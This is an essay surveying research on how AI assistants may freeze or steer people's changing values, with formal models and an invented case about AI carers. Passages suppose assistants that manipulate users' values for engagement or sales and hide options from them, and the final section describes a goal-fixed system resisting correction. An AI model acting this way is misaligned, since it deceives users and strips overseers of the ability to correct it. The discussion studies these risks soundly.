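Users might be expected to abandon an assistant that holds them back. In the model, the probability that someone uses the assistant is

P = exp(−γ‖V − M‖²)

where ‖V − M‖ is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's model of them, and γ is 5 by default. Only that distance matters, so a user whose assistant shares her outdated values has no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In the example of steady drift the gap is 0.02, which makes P about 99.8 percent. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape, because it hides from users how far the assistant's model has fallen behind.

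The harm from the trap can still be small. The model scores how well someone does as exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between E and whichever values guide the action. Since the user delegates nearly everything to the assistant, which is 0.1 behind E, she scores about 0.98, compared with about 0.997 without the assistant. At the default settings, a slow drift hardly lowers her score, and most of the danger comes from large shocks or much stronger influence.

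The equations also treat the strength of the assistant's pull, α, as constant no matter how much people use the assistant. Users in the model therefore could not escape the pull by giving up the assistant, although real users could, at least if they noticed the problem.

### Subcultures, developers and institutions

Communities that need different values may lose them through contact with each other. Suppose two groups live in different conditions, so that the best value for one is +1 and for the other −1, and their members influence each other. When the ideals stay fixed, the groups settle at plus and minus

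w/(w + 2k)

With the default settings, this puts the two groups at +0.33 and −0.33, where neither group's values suit its conditions. As k grows, both approach the average, zero.

The assistants don't cause this collapse, because once the world stops changing, each assistant's model comes to match its user's values and no longer shifts them. The collapse depends on people averaging their contacts' values regardless of who those contacts are. With conformist copying, neighbouring groups can stay different. Tomašev and colleagues likewise found that separate clusters formed when simulated people could drop contacts and form new ones with people who shared their values.

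Developers can cause a more persistent loss of variety. Companies train assistants on written principles as well as on what users want, and Tomašev and colleagues represent these principles by a fixed point C that also attracts M. The assistant's model then settles between the user's values and C, so it keeps pulling the user towards C even when nothing else changes. If C attracts M as strongly as the user's values do and lies midway between the two groups, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 without any contact with each other. If C lies at +1, the first group stays at +1 and the second moves from −1 to 0. A company whose principles suited the first group might see no sign of a problem among those users.

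Institutions can slow down too. Schools, courts and employers help determine which values serve people well, and they respond to what people already believe. To represent this, Tomašev and colleagues let E move towards the population's average values at a rate κ. If outside forces alone would move E at speed v, its actual speed becomes

v/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

When κ is 0.05, society changes at half the outside speed without assistants and at a third of it with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people and institutions slow each other down.

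### An adaptive remedy

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence when its user has fallen behind the world. If d is the distance between V and E, then α changes at the rate

−ηαd² + r(α₀ − α)

The first part lowers α when d is large, and the second returns it to its normal level α₀. The constants η and r set the speed of each. If d stayed constant, α would fall to half its normal level when ηd² equalled r, and to a tenth when ηd² equalled 9r. In the paper's simulation of a sudden shock, an assistant with α fixed at 0.8 kept its user close to the old values, while the adaptive one let the user move away from them.

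Reducing α is not enough by itself, because M can stay near the old values while the user adjusts, and the assistant then pulls the user back when α recovers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also raise the learning rate λ whenever d is large, so that M keeps up with the user.

Nobody observes d. To measure it, an assistant would have to know which values best suit present conditions, and if it knew that, it could tell people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals, but the obvious ones, satisfaction and continued use, stay high in a trust trap. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a related difficulty, since it treats alignment as controlling an AI system's effects on human states that developers can observe only indirectly. It proposes modeling a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and what an AI system does separately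 from how it presents information, so that developers can trace a change to its source.

A simpler remedy is to always keep λ high, which doesn't require anyone to know E. With λ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the lag under steady drift falls from 0.08 to 0.048. But this works only if the assistant can read its user's values accurately. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved many trade-offs. Some participants seemed to have simplified their reasoning, while others varied more or less at random.

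A fast learner would treat much of this variation as a change in values. If each reading of V contains an independent random error, averaging over time with λ at 0.1 leaves about 23 percent of the error's typical size in M, compared with about 58 percent with λ at 0.5. A slower assistant is less affected by moods and slips of attention, but it keeps outdated values for longer. To tell a change in values from an error, an assistant would need to know why people changed their answers, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal this.

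### What the model takes for granted

The parameter α, which Tomašev and colleagues call "alignment strength", measures how strongly an assistant influences its user, not how accurately it understands her. An assistant that understood its user perfectly but only booked her train tickets would have an α near zero. Accuracy depends on λ, and under steady drift the gap between V and M is v/λ whatever the value of α. The term "alignment strength" could therefore mislead readers into concluding that well-aligned AI systems hold people back, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their use of it may not be standard.

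They also prove that, under steady drift, a larger α always leaves people worse off, so any fixed level of influence does some harm. This follows almost directly from how they built the model. M is a record of what the user used to value, and the assistant's only effect is to pull her towards it. The assistant can't tell her about new conditions or help her think. An assistant that did would raise w, and doubling w from 0.05 to 0.1 would reduce the lag to 0.04, the same as with no assistant. An assistant could also make things worse by filtering what people learn about the world. In an extension of the model, if half of what a user learns about current conditions reflects M instead of E, the lag rises to 0.18. So whether assistants hold people back may depend more on how they affect learning than on how closely they match their users.

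The lag doubles only if E keeps moving in the same direction. In the simulations, smooth drift is a random walk, so E often reverses direction. Ignoring social contacts and exploration, the user's typical distance from E would then be only about 0.006 without the assistant and 0.009 with it. A user who is slow to follow a change loses less if the change soon reverses. Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations, for example, recently fell slightly after rising.

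The most questionable assumption is that people do better by moving towards E. If a new government rewards citizens who inform on their neighbours, E moves towards informing, and the model counts a user as badly adapted if her assistant slows her move in that direction. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this limitation and note that attachment to past values could protect people from some catastrophes. Research on cultural evolution gives further reason for doubt, because a value can spread through prestige or punishment even if it harms the people who hold it.

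No one in the simulated population is born or dies, so the model also leaves out changes that come from new generations replacing old ones. An assistant that only pulled people back toward their own past values would slow this kind of change much less, because children have few past values. An assistant that taught children what earlier users believed could slow it considerably.

### The lock-in hypothesis

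Even if each person's assistant learns quickly, a population's beliefs could become fixed because people and AI systems keep confirming them to each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback will eventually lead people to agree on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In one model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. At every step, each person receives a new, imperfect piece of evidence and tells an AI system what they now believe. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence even though it already contains their own earlier belief. They count the same evidence twice and become more confident, the system learns from their increased confidence, and the next round repeats the mistake.

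The outcome depends on how many people there are and how far they and the AI system trust each other. Let n be the number of people, a the weight the system gives to each person's stated belief, and b the weight each person gives to the system's. If

nab > 1

the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Below this threshold, the repeated evidence fades and the group approaches the truth. Above it, confidence grows exponentially while genuine evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the early errors win. With nab at 1.1, confidence doubles about every 15 rounds. For 100 people, a and b need only be slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that large groups don't automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each individual opinion less weight in a larger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking and whatever AI systems learn without people.

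The quantity in the model has a true value, so a population can end up with the wrong answer. A question such as whether loyalty to family should come before loyalty to the village may have no right answer. The same process could then make a population certain of whichever view happened to lead early on.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people discussing four contested topics from the online forum Reddit, including population decline. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played all the people and an authority that summarised their opinions. After repeated consultations, opinion on all four topics ended up near one extreme. The simulation shows how the process might unfold, but it is weak evidence about real people because one model played every role, its instructions told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence from outside.

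For real-world evidence, they analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts from people's messages, identified the 2.5 percent most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They found more consistent support around the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates with enough data. This would make sense if new versions had learned from recent users and repeated their ideas to them. In a separate analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, variety declined after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

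People's messages to a chatbot are also an uncertain guide to their values. Someone who used to ask about religion may have started using the chatbot for work without any change in her faith. Qiu and colleagues are not sure why variety fell after the updates, and they call their evidence preliminary. They suggest that AI companies could run better tests by randomly assigning users to different versions.

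### Freezing values and steering them

A value learner that freezes people's values at least preserves values that somebody held, whereas one that steers them may produce values that nobody chose. But freezing can also preserve serious mistakes. An assistant that had learned from Americans in 1990, when most of them condemned same-sex relations, could have delayed the later shift toward acceptance. Steering could have hastened or prevented that shift, depending on who set the direction. In either case, whether the result was legitimate would depend partly on how it came about.

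Reducing one danger can increase the other. An assistant that quickly adopts its user's current values won't hold her to her old ones, but it will also adopt values that an advertiser, a government or the assistant itself has just given her. If developers then train it to maximise her satisfaction by those values, they recreate the incentive to convert Bob. Judging the assistant by her original values would remove that incentive, but could stop her from changing her mind.

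The same incentive can also produce freezing. Tomašev and colleagues' assistant has no goals of its own, but suppose a company trained it to be used as much as possible. In the single-user equations, after a jump of 1.5 in E, usage dips to about 72 percent when α is 0.1 but only to about 94 percent when α is 0.5. With the stronger influence, the user hardly moves away from the assistant's picture of her, so it continues to suit her. Training for usage would therefore favour the assistant that holds her back. Like Krueger and colleagues' news site, the system makes people more predictable, but here it does so by keeping them as they are.

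At present, there is more evidence for steering than for freezing. In the experiments on writing assistants, people's stated opinions moved towards positions the researchers had set in advance, not towards the writers' own past views. The evidence for freezing comes mainly from models and from the mixed data on chatbot conversations. But freezing would be harder to detect. Researchers can detect steering when people move towards a position an AI system favours. To detect freezing, they would have to know how far people's values would have moved without the AI system. People who don't use AI assistants can serve as a rough comparison, although their friends, teachers and employers may use them. That comparison will become less reliable as assistants become more common.

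## Ways to aim at values that change

A developer who wants an AI system to avoid freezing or steering people's values still has to decide which values the system should act on. Some proposals specify a set of values directly, such as the values people hold today or would hold if they knew more. Others are based on how people came to hold their values, or leave the decision to a procedure that people can accept. Comparing them is easier with a single invented case.

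In this case, 70 percent of a country's adults believe that people must care for their ageing parents in person. Companies then start selling AI carers, machines that can cook for an old person, wash and lift them, and keep them company. Belief in the duty falls by two percentage points a year, reaching 30 percent after twenty years. In a neighbouring country that banned AI carers, it falls from 70 percent to 55 over the same period.

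Suppose a health service uses an AI system to arrange care. A widow of 82 can no longer manage alone, and her son, who lives three hours away, asks the system what he should do. The system can pay for him to take leave and move in with her, or send an AI carer. Families may refuse its advice, but many follow it, and the health service plans its budget around it. To keep the comparison simple, assume the system recommends whichever kind of care the majority favors. The ways to aim at changing values differ in whose views count.

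| Option | Support for the duty that the system uses in year 20 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze values at the year before AI carers | 70% | Son moves in |
| Follow current values | 30% | AI carer |
| Average the past 20 years | 50% | Tie |
| Estimate values without AI | About 55% | Son moves in |
| Extrapolate what people would want if they knew more | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weigh past, present and future selves | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

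### Freezing, following and averaging

If developers freeze the target at what people valued in the year before AI carers arrived, the system will tell the son to move in with his mother. Nobody can change its advice by persuading the public to want AI carers, and surveys from that year provide plenty of evidence about the target. But the people who answered those surveys had never used an AI carer. Many may have been comparing looking after a parent themselves with an understaffed nursing home, so we can't infer what they would have thought of a machine that looks after a parent well. The same problem arises with each new technology.

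The date is also arbitrary. It would be less arbitrary if people had a natural set of values before anyone interfered with them, but every child has some kind of upbringing. Even hunter-gatherer societies differ a good deal in their customs.

A system that follows current values will send the AI carer. This respects the people who have to live with the result, but the system will follow their new values no matter what changed them, even if it was the system's own advice to thousands of families. AI safety researchers often argue that an agent with a fixed goal will resist changes to that goal. That resistance wouldn't protect people's values here, because a goal of satisfying whatever people want stays the same when their wants change. The system would still have an incentive to convert people, as in the example of Bob.

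Averaging over time slows the change. Current support for the duty passes 50 percent in year 10, but a twenty-year average passes it in year 20 and a fifty-year average in year 35, a delay of half the averaging period in each case. A short-lived fad therefore has little effect. But if the change lasts, the average will eventually reach 30 percent too, even if the change began with a dishonest advertising campaign. To limit how far the target moves, as well as how fast, developers would have to penalise departures from a fixed reference point, such as the values of a certain date or the evolved dispositions that Dearnaley proposed.

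Averaging values over a longer period also gives more weight to the dead. In an average over everyone who has ever lived, people alive today would count for about a fourteenth of the total. The system would have to guess what most of the others valued, because they left no written record.

### Values in a world without AI

One way to estimate what people would value without AI's influence is to look at the neighbouring country, which had no AI carers. Support there still fell by 15 points, perhaps because families became smaller. If support here would also have fallen by 15 points without AI carers, then AI carers account for the other 25 points of the fall. A system that removed their influence would use the figure of 55 percent and tell the son to move in.

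But a country that bans AI carers may already have been more attached to family care or more cautious about technology. AI carers may also have influenced its citizens through foreign films or relatives abroad.

The system would also have to decide which effects of AI to leave out. AI may have helped discover the drug that has kept the widow alive, and it may have created the job that took her son three hours away. Imagining a world in which AI exists but influences nobody is harder still, because even programs that aren't designed to persuade anyone can influence people. Chess programs, for example, have changed how people play and think about chess.

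Some of the influence may also have been good. Suppose that once machines could do the work, many sons learned that their mothers had always hated being bathed by their sons. This discovery weakened the sons' belief in the duty, and few of them would want an AI system to disregard what they had learned.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act on these idealised wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky intended this as the start of a process that might later lead to a different rule.

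In the widow's case, better knowledge could settle part of the disagreement. Some people believe in the duty because they expect strangers to neglect the old. They might change their minds if good studies found that people with AI carers lived longer and were no lonelier. Others believe that a son owes his mother his own time, however well somebody else could look after her. Facts about AI carers would not change that belief, so the extrapolated wishes might still conflict.

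Yudkowsky's proposal relies on what Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This axiom holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to produce other consistent geometries, and ask what AI safety would look like without assuming convergence. They point out that many disagreements have survived more education, information and time to think. Because no real debate has come close to ideal conditions, persistent disagreement can't show that ideal debaters would disagree, but it does make relying on their agreement unsafe.

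The condition about growing up together raises a separate problem, because it seems to require a forecast of how a culture would develop. Small differences can have large effects. In the earlier model that combined conformity with a preference for one variant, the variant died out when its starting share was 20 percent and took over when it was 30 percent. Cultural evolution as a whole may be chaotic, in the mathematical sense that small errors in a forecast keep growing.

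If such errors doubled every five years, an error of one percentage point today would become 16 points in twenty years. Measuring opinion a hundred times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 33 years, because the error would grow back to its original size in fewer than seven doublings. The forecast would also have to cover the decisions of other AI systems as capable as the one making it, as well as future inventions, which a system could not predict in detail without inventing them itself.

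Forecasters can sometimes predict a range of outcomes when they can't predict a particular one, as they do with climate and weather. The system might find that support for the duty would probably settle between 20 and 60 percent. But it would then need a rule for combining the possible futures, and if half of them ended near 20 percent and half near 60, the average of about 40 percent would describe none of them.

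Nobody has measured how chaotic cultural change is, and it may vary with the topic. American views on adultery have barely moved in fifty years, whereas the trend in views on same-sex relations reversed unexpectedly. A modest extrapolation also avoids much of the difficulty. Asking what the son would want after trying both arrangements for a month doesn't require forecasting the whole culture, but this kind of extrapolation is less useful for deciding what a society should value in a century.

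### Weighing past, present and future selves

Individuals also face choices that will change their values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls the resulting experiences personally transformative. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced such a choice when deciding whether to adopt a child, and explains the problem in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). Someone may not want children now but expect to value them above almost everything else after becoming a parent. Research by Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values also change, moving towards those of their new country. It is unclear whether people facing such choices should decide by their present values or by the ones they expect to acquire.

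Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group. It has to give some weight to future selves because the decision affects them, though it may be allowed to favour itself a little. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. So the widow's son could reasonably move in with her even if he dreads it, because he expects to be glad of it within a year.

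Pettigrew sees similar problems for governments, and for societies that try to shape the far future. Suppose that the government had foreseen the change in opinion before AI carers went on sale. If it gave the present population a weight of w and the future population the rest, support for the duty would be

70w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 40w

This is exactly 50 percent when the weights are equal. Giving the present even slightly more weight would make care in person the better choice. The case for it might be stronger still if the widow's generation gave up jobs to nurse their own parents and the country now owes them something for it. Pettigrew accepts that his argument does not determine the exact weights, and in this case the result depends on them.

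The government's choice also affects the future population's views. If it bans AI carers, future support for the duty will be 55 percent, and the equally weighted average will rise from 50 to 62.5. If a manufacturer could use advertising to push future support down to 10 percent, the average would fall to 40, and the decision would go in its product's favor. To prevent this, the government would have to give less weight to values that came from manipulation, so it would need a way to judge how values change.

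### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

People can judge a change in values, whether sudden or slow, by how it came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can change, legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. It concludes that developers should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. Judging how a change came about avoids having to choose between the old values and the new, each of which usually looks better by its own standards.

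Imagine that three people in the country with AI carers have stopped believing in the duty. Ines spent a month with her father and an AI carer, asked him what he preferred, and could have sent the machine back at any time. Tomas used an assistant from a company that also sells AI carers. The assistant hid the paid-leave scheme from him and kept telling him that his father would resent his help. Marta's assistant listed AI carers first whenever she asked about care, and she gradually began to see them as normal.

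Most people would accept the way Ines changed and object to what happened to Tomas. A plausible criterion is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Marta's case is less clear. Nobody deceived her, but she never set out to reconsider anything. Many of AI's effects on culture are probably more like her case.

The result for the country depends on how the system treats the unclear cases. Suppose that, of the 40-point fall in support, 15 points came from people like Ines, 10 from people like Tomas, and 15 from young adults who grew up with AI carers and replaced older people who had not. If the system cancels only the changes caused by deception, support for the duty is 40 percent, and it recommends the AI carer. If it cancels the generational change too, support is 55 percent, and it tells the son to move in. The criterion gives little help with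 that choice, because children don't direct the upbringing that forms their first values.

Self-direction is also hard to explain in adults. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a paradox. If a new value follows from values someone already has, the person has only worked out what they were committed to all along. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happened to them. Callard's solution is that a person can be guided by a value they are still trying to acquire. A son might spend weekends caring for his father because he suspects it is worthwhile in a way he can't yet appreciate. This explains how people can deliberately acquire a value, but most of those who drifted away from the duty were not trying to acquire one.

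The values people held before AI may also fail the test. If the old norm in practice required daughters to give up their jobs, and they had little say in it, then the original 70 percent partly resulted from pressure. An AI system that protected that norm from illegitimate influence would preserve the effects of earlier illegitimate influence.

The emphasis on self-direction may also reflect an individualist culture. In a society where people think grown children should defer to their elders, they would see nothing improper in a daughter changing her view because her grandmother told her to. Developers could instead forbid only deceiving or trapping people. That weaker standard might be acceptable in more places, but it would permit everything that happened to Marta.

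### Fair procedures and written principles

Another approach asks people to agree on principles for AI systems while still disagreeing about values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes. They object that telling a system to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it too little guidance when several people are affected, and doesn't justify its conduct to them.

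The country might convene an assembly of old people, their children and care workers. Its members could disagree about the duty and still agree that nobody should receive an AI carer without consenting to it, and that families who provide care themselves should get the same financial support. The assembly could meet again every five years, so its principles could change as people's values do. This would suit the widow better than the majority rule, because somebody would have to ask her what she wants.

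Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. That problem is real but perhaps smaller, since people who disagree with a verdict often still accept the court's authority. A fair process can still endorse the results of manipulation if its members got their opinions from biased assistants. Its organisers would have to consider what influenced the members beforehand as well as how they debate.

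Cultures also differ over what is fair. Leibo and colleagues list equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, and respect for an established hierarchy. An assembly in which a 20-year-old has the same vote as her grandfather follows the idea of equal shares. A council of elders might seem fairer to people who believe in respecting an established hierarchy.

According to MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current methods such as crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI fall short where people reasonably disagree about morality, because none gives enough reason to think that a controversial answer is right, or enough political authority to impose it. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, they suggest treating AI systems more like public health officials, who are unelected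 but work under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that other people can challenge. The widow's son could then ask why the system recommended an AI carer, and appeal. A rise in appeals would also be a useful sign that values had changed. But this approach depends on working democratic institutions, which many countries lack.

Another problem with written principles, according to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026), is that they are usually too general to determine what to do in a particular case. The paper cites findings that in a substantial portion of the comparisons used to train AI systems, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. For example, "Support family relationships" could be a reason for the son to move in, or to send a machine so that his visits are less exhausting.

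A developer could therefore keep the same principle for twenty years while its meaning in practice reversed. Razeghi adds that many such judgements appear only in a system's answers once people are using it, and that audits of other collections of answers can miss them. The health service would have to examine the advice families were receiving to notice that an interpretation had changed.

### Norms that communities negotiate

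Leibo and colleagues would give up the search for a single target and have AI systems learn what is appropriate in each setting. They base this on the view that societies hold together because conventions, courts and habits of compromise let people manage their disagreements, even when they never resolve them. They propose four design principles: give systems more information about their context, let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, keep updating those norms through feedback, and divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

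Under this approach, the system might recommend family care in a farming valley and AI carers in the capital, and each community could change its norms at its own pace. But if the widow lives in the valley and her son in the capital, the two norms conflict. Leibo and colleagues expect such conflicts and would rely on institutions to settle them. A daughter in the valley who wants to keep her job also needs protection from her own community, so the wider society would have to limit what each community may demand. Leibo and colleagues accept that communities should respect such limits.

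Quick changes also call for caution, because people often can't tell which of their customs are important when their neighbours punish breaches of useful and useless rules alike. Perhaps the old duty helped by providing regular company, while the rule that sons must do the cooking achieved nothing. A community that dropped both at once might not understand what it had lost until much later.

The same fact makes approval and punishment a poor guide to what a community should do. Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, so a system that learned from punishment could learn to enforce burning the forest. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that coercion and habit can keep a norm stable while people privately disagree with it. They also recognise that powerful AI systems might manipulate the feedback, and say developers should build decentralised feedback that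 grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they don't describe how this would work.

They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that the means of managing conflict can be studied rigorously even though the content of norms varies. But their framework isn't culturally neutral either. It puts peaceful coexistence ahead of being right, which some religious and political movements reject, and they describe some of its safeguards as principles that particular systems, such as liberal democracy, use to protect pluralism. They openly defend these principles as practical and historically contingent. People who already want to live peacefully with those they disagree with have good reason to accept them, but others may not.

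### Learning from the history of moral change

An AI system might also learn how values have changed in the past and use this to anticipate how they will change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this progress alignment in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained language models to stand in for the people of each century. They use each model's answers to 5,104 questions to score it on 19 aspects of morality and worldview.

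In their tests, an AI system encounters the nine centuries in order. The first task is to keep up with each century's values, and the second is to anticipate those of later centuries. In the third, the stand-ins also learn from the AI system, so it can slow or speed up changes in their values. The researchers compared systems that followed each century's preferences with systems that extrapolated the trend.

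Neither approach was clearly better. When they trained the systems by direct preference optimisation, following scored slightly higher even on the prediction task, with 31.7 against 31.3 and 30.1 for two kinds of extrapolation. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the more complex kind of extrapolation scored 29.5 and following scored 23.3. The simpler kind did not come first on any task. A simple trend can mislead. In the case of the AI carers, support for the duty fell from 70 percent to 30, and extending that straight line for another twenty years puts support at −10 percent.

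Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory, and report that their models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The steps are also so long that the whole change in attitudes towards care would fit into a fifth of one step, and nine steps provide little data for learning how values change.

The larger problem is that the tasks on prediction and joint change count later values as better, since systems score higher for resembling later centuries. Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because it assumes no particular direction of progress. Yet under this scoring, the fall in support for the duty would count as progress even if a manufacturer had caused it by deceiving everyone.

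Their sources are also more than 99 percent English by number of documents, a lack of cultural diversity that they acknowledge. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Heng (2024) criticises the common picture of moral history in which our ancestors solved moral problems by applying liberal values. Someone raised to see care for parents as a central virtue might describe the same twenty years as a decline. A historical record would be more useful to an AI system if it covered several cultures and recorded how each change happened and whether people later regretted it.

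### Whether people can change the goal later

Whichever of these options is used, it matters whether people can replace the goal later. A highly capable system that treated its goal as final would have a reason to resist correction, because a system with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. Whoever chose the goal would then have chosen it for every later generation.

Suppose the country builds such a system and ties it permanently to the values of the year before AI carers arrived. Even if everyone later agreed that this was a mistake, they could not undo it. If the country instead sets no limit, support for the duty might fall to 30 percent, then to 5, and eventually people might see no point in visiting their parents at all. The people alive at the time could approve of each step, even though the final result would have appalled those who built the system. Genetic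 engineering could go further by changing the attachments children form in the first place.

If people can correct the system, they don't have to make this choice permanently. They could try one option for a few years, examine its effects on families, and switch to another. But the people who decide whether to switch will have spent those years taking the system's advice. The country could judge better if some regions had used a different system, or none, during that time.
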